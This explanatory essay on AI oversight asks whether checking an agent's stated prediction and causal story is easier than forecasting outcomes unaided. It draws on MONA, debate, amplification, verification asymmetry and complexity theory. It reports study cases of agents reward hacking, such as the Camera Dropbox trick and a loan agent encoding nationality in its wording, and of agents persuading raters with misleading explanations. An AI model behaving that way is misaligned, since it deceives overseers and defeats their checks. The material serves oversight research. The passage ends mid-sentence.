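# Checking an AI's stated prediction versus predicting the outcome unaided

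## An overseer who must judge an action before its effects are known

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system acts, something scores the action, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. In chess, the rules of the game determine the score. No such rules exist for running a city's transport or advising a patient, so a person or team has to score what the system proposes. That person or team, who may have AI tools to help, is the overseer, and the AI system is the agent. Sometimes the overseer's rating is used to train the agent, and sometimes the action goes ahead only if the rating is high enough. In both cases, the overseer has to judge what the action will cause, usually before it has had any effect.

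The overseer can predict the consequences unaided, from the action alone. Alternatively, the agent can say what it expects to happen and why, and the overseer can check what it said.

Suppose a city council's AI adviser proposes halving bus fares. It predicts that average commutes will fall by four minutes within a year, because cheaper fares will attract more bus riders, leaving fewer cars on the road, shorter queues and faster trips. The council has to decide how good the proposal is.

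### Why the rating has to contain a forecast

The council wants to rate the proposal this week, but the commutes it cares about are a year away. Waiting might be tolerable for a single decision about fares, but training takes a great many ratings. Some actions, such as funding basic research in the hope of an eventual cancer treatment, produce their benefits only after decades, which is too long for any training run to wait. The council could also cut fares for a fortnight and count passengers before rating the proposal. That would be useful evidence, but somebody would still have to use those passenger counts to predict next year's commutes. The rating therefore combines the overseer's own forecast of what the action will lead to with a value judgement about how good that would be.

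Comparing actions makes the forecast a little easier. If the council separately estimates next year's average commute with and without the fare cut, then subtracts, the errors in the two estimates can easily be larger than four minutes. Asking directly which option leaves commutes shorter still requires a forecast, but it should avoid some of that error because roadworks and the state of the economy affect both options.

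An agent that learns from such ratings learns to propose what the overseer expects to turn out well. If the adviser can see that a fare cut would work but the council can't, the council rates the proposal low, and training makes the adviser less likely to propose it. Even if the agent predicts outcomes far better than the overseer does, that extra foresight doesn't raise its ratings.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) deliberately uses this limit as a safety measure. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its immediate reward plus the rewards it can expect later. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's forecast. In a situation s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises I(s, a) + A(s, a), where I is the immediate reward and A, the "approval", is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.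 Approval must not depend on the action's observed effects. Training can then teach the agent long-range planning only through the overseer's judgement, so the agent gains nothing from a long scheme whose point the overseer can't see.

A test by Farquhar and colleagues shows what this prevents. In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent is supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the block going in. An agent with a long planning horizon learns to push a block in front of the camera and then score twice. The short-sighted agent with approval does not learn this trick, but its performance depends on the quality of the forecast. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent did the intended task less consistently, although a somewhat longer horizon could still produce strong performance without the cheating.

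The approval in that grid world started from a correct solution to the task, which no real overseer has. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with approval from a learned model. With perfect approval, the original agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time and never cheated, while ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time. Heath's best run with a learned overseer also never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, against roughly a million in the original experiments, and Heath reads the result mainly as a sign of too little optimisation. The whole drop therefore shouldn't be attributed to the overseer's poor foresight. The run does show that an agent can be harmless under an imperfect overseer because it gets little done.

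Even a well-trained agent will miss some good actions if it is limited to those whose value its overseer can foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, move 37 of their second game, that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A human rating the move in advance would have marked it down, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that reaching such a move with their method would be "difficult, if not impossible". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the same dilemma in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The humans can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse, but a policy of refusing means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible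 things your AI could do".

### Letting the agent explain

Before refusing, one option is to have the agent output an explanation along with its action. The overseer could use the explanation as a hint when rating the action. It would still base the rating on its own forecast rather than take the agent's word for anything, but it would no longer have to make that forecast from scratch.

Farquhar and colleagues note that evaluating a plan is easier in practice than generating and executing one. The overseer can therefore approve an action if it predicts the action will be useful in the agent's hands, even if the overseer couldn't follow it up successfully itself. They also allow the agent to argue for its action before the overseer rates it, but warn that this can make the agent more likely to earn a high rating with a single bad action. Their method removes the incentive to set up a trick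 over many steps, but the agent still has an incentive to convince a human rater, at the time of rating, that the action will go well.

A stated consequence is an effect that the agent says its action will have, such as the four-minute fall in average commutes within a year in the bus case. The causal story is the series of steps by which the action is supposed to produce that effect, and each cause-and-effect step is a link. The adviser's story has four links: cheaper fares attract more riders, more riders mean fewer cars, fewer cars mean shorter queues, and shorter queues make trips faster. Checking means judging whether the stated consequence is true, using the causal story as a guide. It covers only the forecasting half of the rating, so the council could be certain of the four minutes and still think them a poor use of the money.

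An overseer can also receive a prediction without an explanation of how the action would cause the predicted outcome. Suppose an overseer uses a prediction market to forecast how well an action will turn out, and rates the action by that forecast. Farquhar and colleagues describe how this could fail in another of their test environments, where an agent must rewrite a loan application to remove any sign of the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The agent can cheat by encoding the nationality in its wording. Traders might notice, correctly predict that the agent will score well, and bid the price up. The overseer would then approve the action because of an accurate forecast, without learning that the forecast was high because the agent was cheating. An honest causal explanation would have revealed the cheating.

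Explanations matter even to an overseer who is cleverer than the agent. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an agent that produces an output y with true value U(y) and an overseer that rewards it with B(y). Pursuing the reward amounts to pursuing the true value only if B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as the agent itself could make. Even a cleverer overseer's estimate may fall short of this, because the agent may have had thoughts while producing y that the overseer never had. In one of the entry's examples, the agent fills in part of a sudoku grid, and the overseer wants squares that belong to some complete solution. The agent finds a complete solution and outputs part of it. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but will probably find a different solution, and so can't tell whether the agent's squares belong to one. If the agent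 also provides the rest of its grid, the overseer only has to check the rows, columns and boxes.

### What there is to check

A causal story about bus fares is a good deal messier than a sudoku grid, and "checking" it can mean several things.

The council can check separately whether each link holds. To judge whether halving fares would bring in more riders, it can look at what happened to passenger numbers in other cities that cut fares. A survey at bus stops would help show whether the new riders had switched from driving. A transport engineer can take one question while an economist takes another.

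The overseer can also check whether the links together support the conclusion, which they may not do even if each is true. Suppose that of every 100 commuters, 80 drive, 10 take the bus and 10 walk or cycle, and that halving fares raises bus use by a fifth. That adds two bus riders. If both used to drive, the number of cars falls from 80 to 78, or by 2.5%. If the average commute takes 30 minutes, saving four minutes is a cut of about 13%. The links support the direction of the predicted change but not its size. The roads may be so close to jamming that 2.5% fewer cars would be enough, but the argument includes no evidence that they are.

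The council must also judge whether the story leaves out anything important. Fuller buses take longer at each stop. Emptier roads may tempt people who had given up driving to start again. The bus company, with less money from each passenger, may run fewer buses. The two commuters who left their cars may now have slower journeys, which also count towards the average. None of this contradicts any link in the adviser's story, so an overseer could check every line and still miss it. To find these effects, the council has to think through how a fare cut affects a city, which is much closer to unaided prediction than to checking.

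### Two objections

The first objection to using explanations as hints is that the overseer sometimes needs a hint that shows why an action is bad, and an agent that wants a high rating has no reason to give one. For example, an overseer might ask for an original picture and receive a reworked copy of an existing one. The agent had to look at only one picture to make the copy, but the overseer might have to search through every existing picture to discover the copying unaided. The agent could settle the question by naming the picture it copied, but it would then lose its reward.

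Some good actions also have no short demonstration that they are good. One of Arbital's examples is an agent that should produce cat pictures with no hidden messages. Anyone who knows of a message can prove it is there by decoding it, but there is no comparable proof that a picture contains none. A comment under the entry contrasts this with the sudoku, where the agent can justify its answer and the overseer can easily give it an incentive to do so. According to the comment, realistic cases will have plenty of arguments on both sides, so the problem is how to elicit the arguments against an action.

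Rewarding an agent directly for its explanations causes problems. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considers Christiano's idea of rewarding the agent for the overseer's rating of its action plus a measure of how informative its explanation was. The two parts of that reward conflict whenever a good explanation would lower the rating, and those are the cases where the overseer most needs the explanation. The comment on Arbital adds that an agent that chooses both the action and the explanation will drift towards actions that happen to give it a lot to explain.

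In debate, a second AI system makes the arguments against an action. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems take turns making short statements on opposing sides of a question or proposed action, before a judge who may be much weaker than either of them. The game is zero-sum, so one side gains what the other loses. In the bus case, the second system would earn its reward by telling the council about the slower stops and the cancelled buses. This does not guarantee that a weak judge can reliably tell which side is right.

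The second objection is that an agent can know things because of complicated regularities in its training data, and hints are not enough to show the overseer this knowledge. The adviser may have learned from the records of hundreds of cities to expect, correctly, that fare cuts work in places like this one, with no four-link story behind the expectation. If the council asks for a story anyway, the adviser may give one that has little to do with why it made the prediction.

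Amplification instead tries to strengthen the overseer by letting it split a question among many AI helpers. *My understanding of how IDA works*, an informal wiki page, describes a version in which each generation of AI helps to oversee the next. A team of assistants works out how the human would rate an action if he had a huge amount of time, tools for catching errors and a staff to advise him. They may still ask him small questions about his preferences, which he can answer without understanding the whole plan. In the bus fare example, one helper might go through passenger records while another models the junctions, and together they might recover some of what the adviser learned from its data. But they would have to do this for every new agent, and by the time they can reconstruct why one kind of action works, a more capable agent may be proposing actions whose reasons are harder to find.

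## Why checking a claim can cost less than finding it

The hope that explanations will help an overseer rests on an argument about cost:

1. To predict what an action will cause, an unaided overseer has to search through many possible effects.
2. A stated consequence names the effect to look at, so the overseer can skip the search.
3. A causal story splits the remaining question, whether that effect will really happen, into links that the overseer can test one at a time.
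4. Checking therefore costs less than unaided prediction.

Researchers use the term "verification asymmetry" for a difference in effort between checking an answer and finding it. In the bus case, the difference could be large. Suppose the council's staff can list 200 things that halving fares might do to commutes, and examining each takes an hour. Predicting the outcome unaided would then take them 200 hours. The adviser's story has four links, from cheaper fares to faster trips, and the council asks for a fifth, from faster trips to a four-minute fall in the average for everybody, including people who have moved to the bus. If testing each link takes two hours, testing all five takes ten. These figures are invented, but if the argument is sound, similar time savings should be common.

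### Whether there is a search to skip

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training models for tasks that have no exact check, gives the usual reason why checking an answer can take less work than finding it: producing an answer means searching a vast space of possibilities, while judging one does not. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, measured the difference on BrowseComp, a set of web-research puzzles. One puzzle asks for a video game released in 1992 and gives clues about its series, for example that the fifth game was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game can take a long web search, but anyone with a candidate can look up each clue. The AI model GLM-4.5 made an average of 75.3 calls to its search tool to reach an answer and 18.0 to check one. The difference was much smaller on GAIA, an easier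 set of tasks that took less searching. GLM-4.5 made 17.4 calls to solve a task and 10.6 to check an answer, and another model, K2, made 6.2 and 5.8.

Checks that took few calls also improved the answers. When GLM-4.5 tried each BrowseComp puzzle eight times and the researchers took its most common answer, it got 35.7% right. Increasing the number of tries to 32 raised this to 40.8% but took about 560 more calls. Having the model check its original eight answers instead, and weighting the votes by the results, raised it to 45% with about 100 more calls. But these puzzles are unusually easy to check because each question lists the conditions that the answer must meet. No one can give the council a list of conditions that only a correct forecast of next year's commutes would meet.

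Some tasks involve no search. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking a total takes about as much work as doing the sum. If the council had a reliable traffic model and could type in the new fare, the adviser's explanation would save it very little work. Searches are also short when many of the possible answers are correct. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), if A of S possible answers are correct, guessing at random and checking each guess takes S/A guesses on average. With 200 possible answers, that is 200 guesses if one is correct, but only four if 50 are.

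The council does have to search for the ways fares could change commutes and work out which ones matter. Naming commutes as the outcome doesn't shorten that search much, because the council already knew it cared about them. The adviser's story describes one way fares could change commutes.

### How much a hint can save

Computer scientists have a precise version of skipping the search. Take the question of whether a van can visit 50 addresses in under 100 kilometres. There are far too many possible orders to try them all, but if somebody supplies a route, anyone can add up the distances. The route is a certificate, a hint that lets a checker confirm the answer "yes". NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a checking procedure exists that meets these requirements:

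- If the true answer is yes, some certificate makes the checker accept.
- If the true answer is no, the checker rejects every certificate.
- The length of the certificate and the time to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve that quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly.

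Kaptein (2025), in *A Verifier Hierarchy*, gives an upper bound on how much work a certificate can save. A certificate of b bits can take 2<sup>b</sup> different forms. A solver without one can run the checker on every form and answer yes if the checker ever accepts. So if solving takes at least f steps and checking takes g, then f is at most about 2<sup>b</sup> × g. Each extra bit can at most halve the work. If the adviser only tells the council "yes, this will turn out well", that is one bit, which saves at most about half the work because the council could have tried both answers itself. Pointing to one of 200 possible effects takes about eight bits, which could cut the work by a factor of up to 256. A city council isn't a formal machine, and a long story may save nothing, but the bound helps explain why a causal story can be more useful than a verdict.

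For a problem in NP, every "yes" answer must also have a short proof, but a "no" answer need not. A route under 100 kilometres proves that the van can make its round within that distance, while there may be no short proof that it can't. The claim that a fare cut will bring in riders is like the "yes" answer, because the council can look at evidence for it. The claim that nothing else will lengthen commutes is more like the "no". Some questions about probabilities and plans fall into classes that theorists believe are harder than NP.

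### Halting programs and piles of sand

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people read too much into NP, which is by definition the class of problems where checking is easy. P ≠ NP would therefore show only that checking is easier than finding within that class, which is much less impressive than showing that checking is easier in general.

He gives an example in which checking is harder than finding. It is trivial to write a computer program that halts (eventually finishes), but no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

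Christiano replied that this compares an easy case of making something with the hardest cases of judging it. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making one twelve inches tall. It would be very hard to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough, but whoever ordered the sand can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, an overseer who can't tell whether a program halts can refuse it and ask for a simpler one.

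The halting example also makes the wrong comparison for the council's purposes. It compares the difficulty of making a program with the difficulty of judging one, whereas the council is given an action and wants to know whether an explanation makes it easier to judge. For a fixed yes-or-no question, checking need never be harder in principle than solving, because the checker can ignore the hint. A hint can help a great deal even with halting. If the programmer states that a program halts after 12 million steps, the overseer can check by running it for that many steps, though no amount of running could confirm a claim that it will run forever.

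The reply to Christiano is that asking again may not be safe when an adversary supplies the answers. An adversary looks for cases that seem clear to the overseer but that the overseer has got wrong, and the overseer won't know to send those back. The council does have time to ask repeatedly. If exactly one of the five links is false, and the council tests them in random order until it finds the false one, it needs three tests on average, or six hours. Thirty false stories would take 180 hours, still less than one unaided prediction. But suppose the adviser offers only false stories and the council wrongly accepts 5% of them, independently each time. The chance that at least one of the thirty gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 79%.

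An adversary can also build things that are deliberately hard to check. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes decoys that software makers could plant to waste an attacker's time. Each decoy looks like a weakness but can be exploited only with a number that doesn't exist. A simplified version would ask for a whole number whose square leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 77. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can see that there isn't one, because the square would also have to leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, and squares leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4. The real decoys use the product of two enormous primes, and an attacker who doesn't know the primes has no known quick way to tell whether the number exists.

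Christiano's policy would handle this case because the maker could settle the matter by revealing the primes, and the overseer can refuse anything without such a proof. The policy is less effective against a flaw that gives the overseer no reason to hesitate.

Christiano relies on other AI systems to point out hidden flaws. He argues that it is extremely hard to tell whether a piece of code has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm one that somebody has pointed out. He asked for examples of holes that stay hard to recognise even after someone points them out. One reply was that people would mostly fail to notice such examples, so their absence proves little. Christiano responded that one can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred to confirm, and that in software a critic can settle any argument by breaking in.

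That seems right about software, but a critic of the fare cut can't demonstrate what next year's traffic will be. Even in software, confirming every flaw a critic names doesn't show that no others remain. Obfuscated arguments are another problem. These are long arguments known to contain an error that neither side can locate.

### Refrigerators and contractors

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) uses household goods to question whether checking is easy. Wentworth expects that if he researched a random item in his house in depth, such as the refrigerator, he would find it bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He believes Christiano sees checking as generally easy, and thinks this explains why Christiano is so much more hopeful about handing alignment research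 to AI.

Several commenters on the post rejected this account of Christiano's view. One pointed out that Christiano claims checking is *easier* than producing, whereas Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is *easy*. A refrigerator with hidden flaws counts against Christiano's claim only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaws. Another commenter said they could tell that a water bottle was watertight without knowing how to make one.

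An overseer needs to know both how long checking takes and how much time it saves over unaided prediction. Suppose unaided prediction would take 10,000 hours and checking would take 1,000. Checking would be ten times faster, but a council with one week still couldn't finish it. The council would end up approving the proposal based on a partial check, and the tenfold saving wouldn't indicate how reliable that partial check was.

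Wentworth also used the refrigerator to argue that most real problems lie outside NP. He can't write down a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. A mathematical proof wouldn't help, since he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct. A commenter reasonably objected that nobody has defined a computation here, so the problem can't be that the computation is too hard to carry out. For the overseer, this difficulty mainly affects the value judgement, "this is the best use of the money", which lacks the fairly definite meaning of "average commutes will fall by four minutes".

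Wentworth's example of a software contractor is closer to the forecasting problem. The contractor delivers a lot of code, and Wentworth wants to know whether it does what he asked and has no security holes. Tools exist that prove code meets a formal specification, but he thinks writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code. Wei uses software to make the opposite point, that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. The two examples can both be right because they concern different properties. Clicking around a site shows whether the pages load, but not whether a stranger can read the users' messages.

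Wentworth worries about the less visible properties. In comments under the post, he describes a desk and chair that seemed fine until his neck got sore, because he had been adjusting to an awkward screen without noticing. He argues that the properties one can check are easy to outsource, but that they don't usually include everything important. An opponent accused him of going from "some properties are hard to check" to "all the important ones are". Wentworth answered that a single hard-to-check property is enough to prevent handing over alignment research if human survival depends on it. How far this applies to other cases depends on the stakes. If the council overlooks slower boarding, it loses part of its four minutes and can put the fares back up.

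### Whether the links make small tests

Even a sound explanation helps only if its steps take less work to test than the whole forecast. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested step-by-step checking on very difficult mathematics. Three AI models wrote solutions, human annotators marked every step right or wrong, and each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. The share of steps that a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that approved every step would get the same score for judging as for writing. Scoring higher at judging takes some ability to recognise errors, but perhaps not much. The comparison also measures only accuracy, not how much work the checking took.

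Not all problems can be split up like a proof, either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared checks across scientific tasks. A model can check a DNA sequence against its opposite strand letter by letter. Checking a network of electrical resistors was much harder because the models had to reconstruct the circuit's behaviour, and they made systematic errors when they failed to do so. Some tasks also have quick tests that are incomplete. A stretch of DNA proposed as a gene can pass several of these and fail only on a longer scan.

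The council can test some parts of the bus story separately. For example, it doesn't need to know anything about traffic lights to test whether lower fares attract riders. But whether fewer cars lead to shorter queues depends on whether other people start driving when the roads empty, and that depends on how much shorter the queues get. The council may have to work out a good part of the forecast to test that link properly.

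### How general the asymmetry is

Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he was working on alignment at OpenAI, makes the broadest case that evaluation is easier than generation. Leike uses everyday examples as well as the complexity class NP. Spectators can tell who is winning at sports they could never play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Companies spend far less time judging their employees' work than the employees spend doing it. Leike argues that if these judgements were no better than chance, companies that didn't make them should be outcompeting the rest.

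Leike's most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours to review, with four reviews of three hours each. In an experiment on the reviewing process, committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This suggests that reviewers detected real differences between papers, but chance accounts for much of the agreement. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong if they share a blind spot. Leike grants that the example supports only a claim about writing papers that get into NeurIPS.

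In many of Leike's examples, unlike that of the council, the evaluator can see at least some of an action's results before rating it. Spectators have a scoreboard, shoppers can hold the phone, and a manager can look back on a year's work. Leike leaves open whether evaluation is still easier when the results can't be seen. If reviewers can't run a piece of code because it might be dangerous, he writes, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes the same difficulty as a trade-off. Giving a drug to patients provides direct evidence but may kill them, while a test in a petri dish is safe but may not measure what matters.

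Leike also lists exceptions, where checking is harder than producing. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is yours, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to recognise that some data is an encrypted dog. He also warns that inputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) asked whether anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are good, and answered "I don't know". The same doubt may apply to a small economic policy such as halving bus fares.

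Wei describes tasks where checking an answer takes longer than producing it. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a sentence to propose and years to test. A causal story is somewhat like that essay, because an adviser can produce a plausible link in seconds, while the council needs two hours to find out whether it is true. In the bus example, checking can still save the council time because the alternative is its own, longer search. But if the adviser pads its story with a hundred links, checking them all takes at least as long as that search.

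More recent experience suggests that much depends on whether someone has found a way to measure success. By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic than ever, but in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" after much of a year's research on overseeing them. His optimism rests partly on the areas of alignment research where progress is measurable, and on people still being able to read and understand what the models produce. In August 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported that AI agents assigned to reduce measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, had found methods that outperformed experienced human researchers' ideas. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* raises the concern that other kinds of alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate, even compared with other sciences. This fits Leike's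 claim for a large class of tasks, but it is also roughly what Wentworth would predict.

### What the council really saves

By spending ten hours on the five links, the council learns whether fares affect commutes in the way the adviser described, but not whether commutes will fall by four minutes, because other effects may push the other way. Suppose the five links are among the 200 effects on the staff's list. To confirm that nothing else matters, the council has to examine the other 195 at an hour each, which brings the total to 205 hours, slightly more than it would have spent with no explanation.

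The council can reduce its checking time by preparing in advance. As Wei points out, an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of test cases does much the same for a program. The council could spend 195 hours on a survey of the side effects of fare changes and use it for 20 fare proposals. Each proposal would then take about 20 hours to check, with 10 hours for link-testing and just under 10 for its share of the survey. This works as long as the proposals are similar. An adviser that can foresee more than the council will sometimes propose something the survey doesn't cover, and the council most needs help with those proposals.

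The saving is real, then, under fairly specific conditions:

- Without the explanation, the overseer would face a long search, with no routine calculation to fall back on.
- The overseer can test each link with evidence that is cheap and safe to get, and without redoing the whole forecast.
- The links together account for the size of the stated consequence as well as its direction.
- Something other than the agent's word limits what the story could have left out. In a sudoku the rules do this. For bus fares it might be records of what happened to average commutes in similar cities that halved their fares, since those averages already include the slower boarding and the cancelled buses.
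- The overseer can afford to refuse unclear proposals, and the agent isn't searching for false stories that look clear.
- The whole check, including the search for omissions, fits into the time the overseer has.

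## Many interacting effects: one causal path and the total effect

A council that reads the adviser's story about bus fares quickly could come away believing three different things:

- The fare cut affects commutes by the route the adviser described.
- The fare cut's total effect on commutes, meaning the net change it makes through all causal paths together, is a fall of four minutes.
- Nothing else of importance will happen, for example to air quality or the council's budget.

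The causal story is direct evidence only for the path it describes. The total effect of the fare cut on commutes also depends on paths the story omits. The story has no bearing on whether the council could still pay for its school buses.

### True links, wrong forecast

Suppose the fare cut affects commutes in four ways, with these invented figures:

| Path from the fare cut to commutes | Change in the average commute |
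| --- | --- |
| New bus riders leave their cars at home, so queues shorten | 4 minutes shorter |
| Emptier roads tempt other people to drive | 1.5 minutes longer |
| Crowded buses take longer at each stop | 1 minute longer |
| The bus company, short of money, later cuts services | 2.5 minutes longer |
| All paths together | 1 minute longer |

Every link in the adviser's explanation is true, and four minutes is the correct size for the effect along that path. The council could check every link correctly and still approve a proposal whose total effect is the opposite of what the council wanted.

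A trial might not show the council the problem, because commutes are 1.5 minutes shorter until the service cuts arrive, so the first few months look like a modest success. Passenger numbers would be misleading too, since they rise early on while commutes eventually lengthen. Statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a chapter on how people judge risks, describes a similar case with flood defences. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but they also gave people a false sense of security, and more people built on the flood plain. Each flood then did so much more damage that the average yearly loss in dollars was larger than before the dams. Someone could therefore correctly predict fewer floods and still be badly wrong about flood losses. The larger losses don't show that the dams were a mistake, because people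 also gained from using the land.

### Effects that change one another

Adding up the table assumes that each path has the same effect whatever happens on the others, which may not be true. If the bus company cuts services while ridership is up, fewer buses have to carry more people. Crowding alone adds 1 minute and service cuts alone add 2.5, but together they might add 5 rather than 3.5. Commutes would then lengthen by 2.5 minutes across all paths, and an overseer who examined each effect separately could not see the extra 1.5 minutes.

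The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of effects. Ten effects form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The 200 effects on the council staff's list form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. The earlier estimate of 205 hours for a full check was based on checking the effects one at a time. At an hour per pair, checking the pairs alone would take one full-time employee about ten years.

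Nobody would really check every pair of effects, because most pairs don't matter. Wear on the bus shelters has little to do with how many people walk to work, so a sensible employee would skip that pair. But the employee needs a good reason to treat two effects as separate, and such reasons are sometimes wrong. The nuclear plant at Browns Ferry, Alabama, had several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Slovic and colleagues report that their electrical control cables ran too close together, and that a single fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the core. If each system had a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures were independent, all five would fail together once in ten billion times. An inspector could confirm the 1 in 100 figure for each system without finding out that the one in ten billion figure was wrong.

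### How hard it is to add up the paths

Even if the council and its adviser agree on every cause and effect that matters, they still have to work out the total effect.

Computer scientists often represent such an agreement as a Bayesian network. Each variable, such as "the bus company cuts services", has a node, with arrows from the variables that directly influence it. A table at each node gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of those influences. When the arrows stand for causes, the network can also represent an action's effects.

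Calculating the probability of one fully specified course of events in the network is quick. With 30 yes-or-no variables, it means looking up one number in each of the 30 tables and multiplying them. But finding the probability that commutes get longer means adding up the probabilities of every course of events in which they do. There are about 537 million of these, because the other 29 variables can each be yes or no.

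Some methods are faster than listing all of them, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that no method is quick for every network unless P = NP. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) gives a construction that shows why. It starts with any logical formula, such as "neither x<sub>1</sub> nor x<sub>2</sub> is true, and x<sub>3</sub> is false", makes each variable a fair coin toss, and adds a node for each "and", "or" and "not". The probability that the final node is true equals the share of coin-toss combinations that satisfy the formula, which here is one in eight. So any method that computes exact probabilities in every network can also be used to count the solutions of any formula.

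Counting problems of this kind make up the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"). Solving a problem in NP means deciding whether at least one quickly checkable certificate works, while solving the corresponding problem in #P means counting how many do. Exact inference in Bayesian networks is #P-hard, meaning that a quick method for it would give a quick method for everything in #P. Theorists believe #P to be much harder than NP, according to *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013). Inference is this hard even when the links are certain. In Kwisthout's construction, each "and" or "or" node follows from its inputs with certainty and is easy to check on its own.

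Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting solutions is intractable even for some formulas where finding one is trivial. Suppose one junction jams if there are roadworks or a football match, and another jams if there is a football match or rain. Both can jam at once, since all three causes can occur together. Working out how often both jam takes more effort. If each cause independently has a 50% chance of occurring, both junctions jam in five of the eight combinations. This example can be counted by hand, but Roth showed that no quick method is likely to exist for long formulas of this type, even when each condition mentions very few causes. A causal story describes one way for an outcome to come about, so it resembles finding one solution, whereas working out the total effect is closer to counting them all.

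### Approximate answers

If the council only needs to know the chance of longer commutes to within a percentage point, it can simulate the network instead of calculating the exact probability. In each run, the computer sets the fare to half, draws each remaining variable in turn from its table, and records whether commutes got longer. About 10,000 runs give an estimate that close at least 95% of the time, however many variables the network has. Kwisthout traces this method, forward sampling, to work by Henrion in 1986.

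This makes the hardness results much less of a problem, because predicting what an action will do from a known starting point is the case where forward sampling works. Forward sampling is much worse at estimating the risk of rare disasters. If a proposal has a one in a million chance of halting the whole transport system, 10,000 runs will almost certainly show no halts, and an estimate of zero, give or take one percentage point, offers little reassurance. Guaranteeing an estimate within a fixed percentage of the true probability is hard in general, because the method would have to distinguish a tiny probability from zero, which is enough to determine whether a formula has any solution.

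Evidence about hidden causes also makes approximation hard. The council may have measured last year's queues, which depended on something it can't observe, such as how many people would start driving if the roads were clearer. It then has to infer this hidden cause from the queues before it can predict the effect of the fare cut. One method is to simulate many cities and keep only those whose queues match the measurements. If one run in a million matches, collecting 10,000 matches takes ten billion runs.

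Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that this difficulty is general. As Kwisthout reports their result, unless P = NP, no quick method can guarantee an error below one half for every network with evidence, even if only one variable has been observed. Someone who always answers "50%" without looking at the network is never off by more than one half, so no quick method can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than theirs.

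### Checking a plan and finding one

A proposal may be a plan with several steps, each with an uncertain result. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998) worked out how hard it is to evaluate such a plan and how hard it is to find one.

Their running example is a sandcastle. Digging produces a moat half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat to hold back the waves, and 1/4 if there isn't. The plan is to dig, dig again, and build. It can succeed in three ways:

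- The first dig produces a moat and the castle stands: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- Only the second dig produces a moat, and the castle stands: 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.
- Neither dig works, but the castle stands anyway: 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

The plan's value is the sum of these, 7/16 or about 44%. The explanation "we dig a moat and it protects the castle" describes how the plan is supposed to work, and each step is easy to confirm, but one has to do the sum to learn that the plan fails more often than it succeeds.

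The steps also interact. With three digs and two attempts at building, saving the third dig until after the first attempt is slightly better than doing all the digging first (67.2% against 65.6%), because a failed attempt can destroy the moat.

For larger problems, the difficulty depends on how one describes the world. A flat description lists every possible state. A compact description gives rules for how each feature changes, much as a Bayesian network does. The sandcastle has only four states, but a world with 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion, so any realistic description of a city has to be compact. For plans that don't contain loops, Littman and colleagues proved the following:

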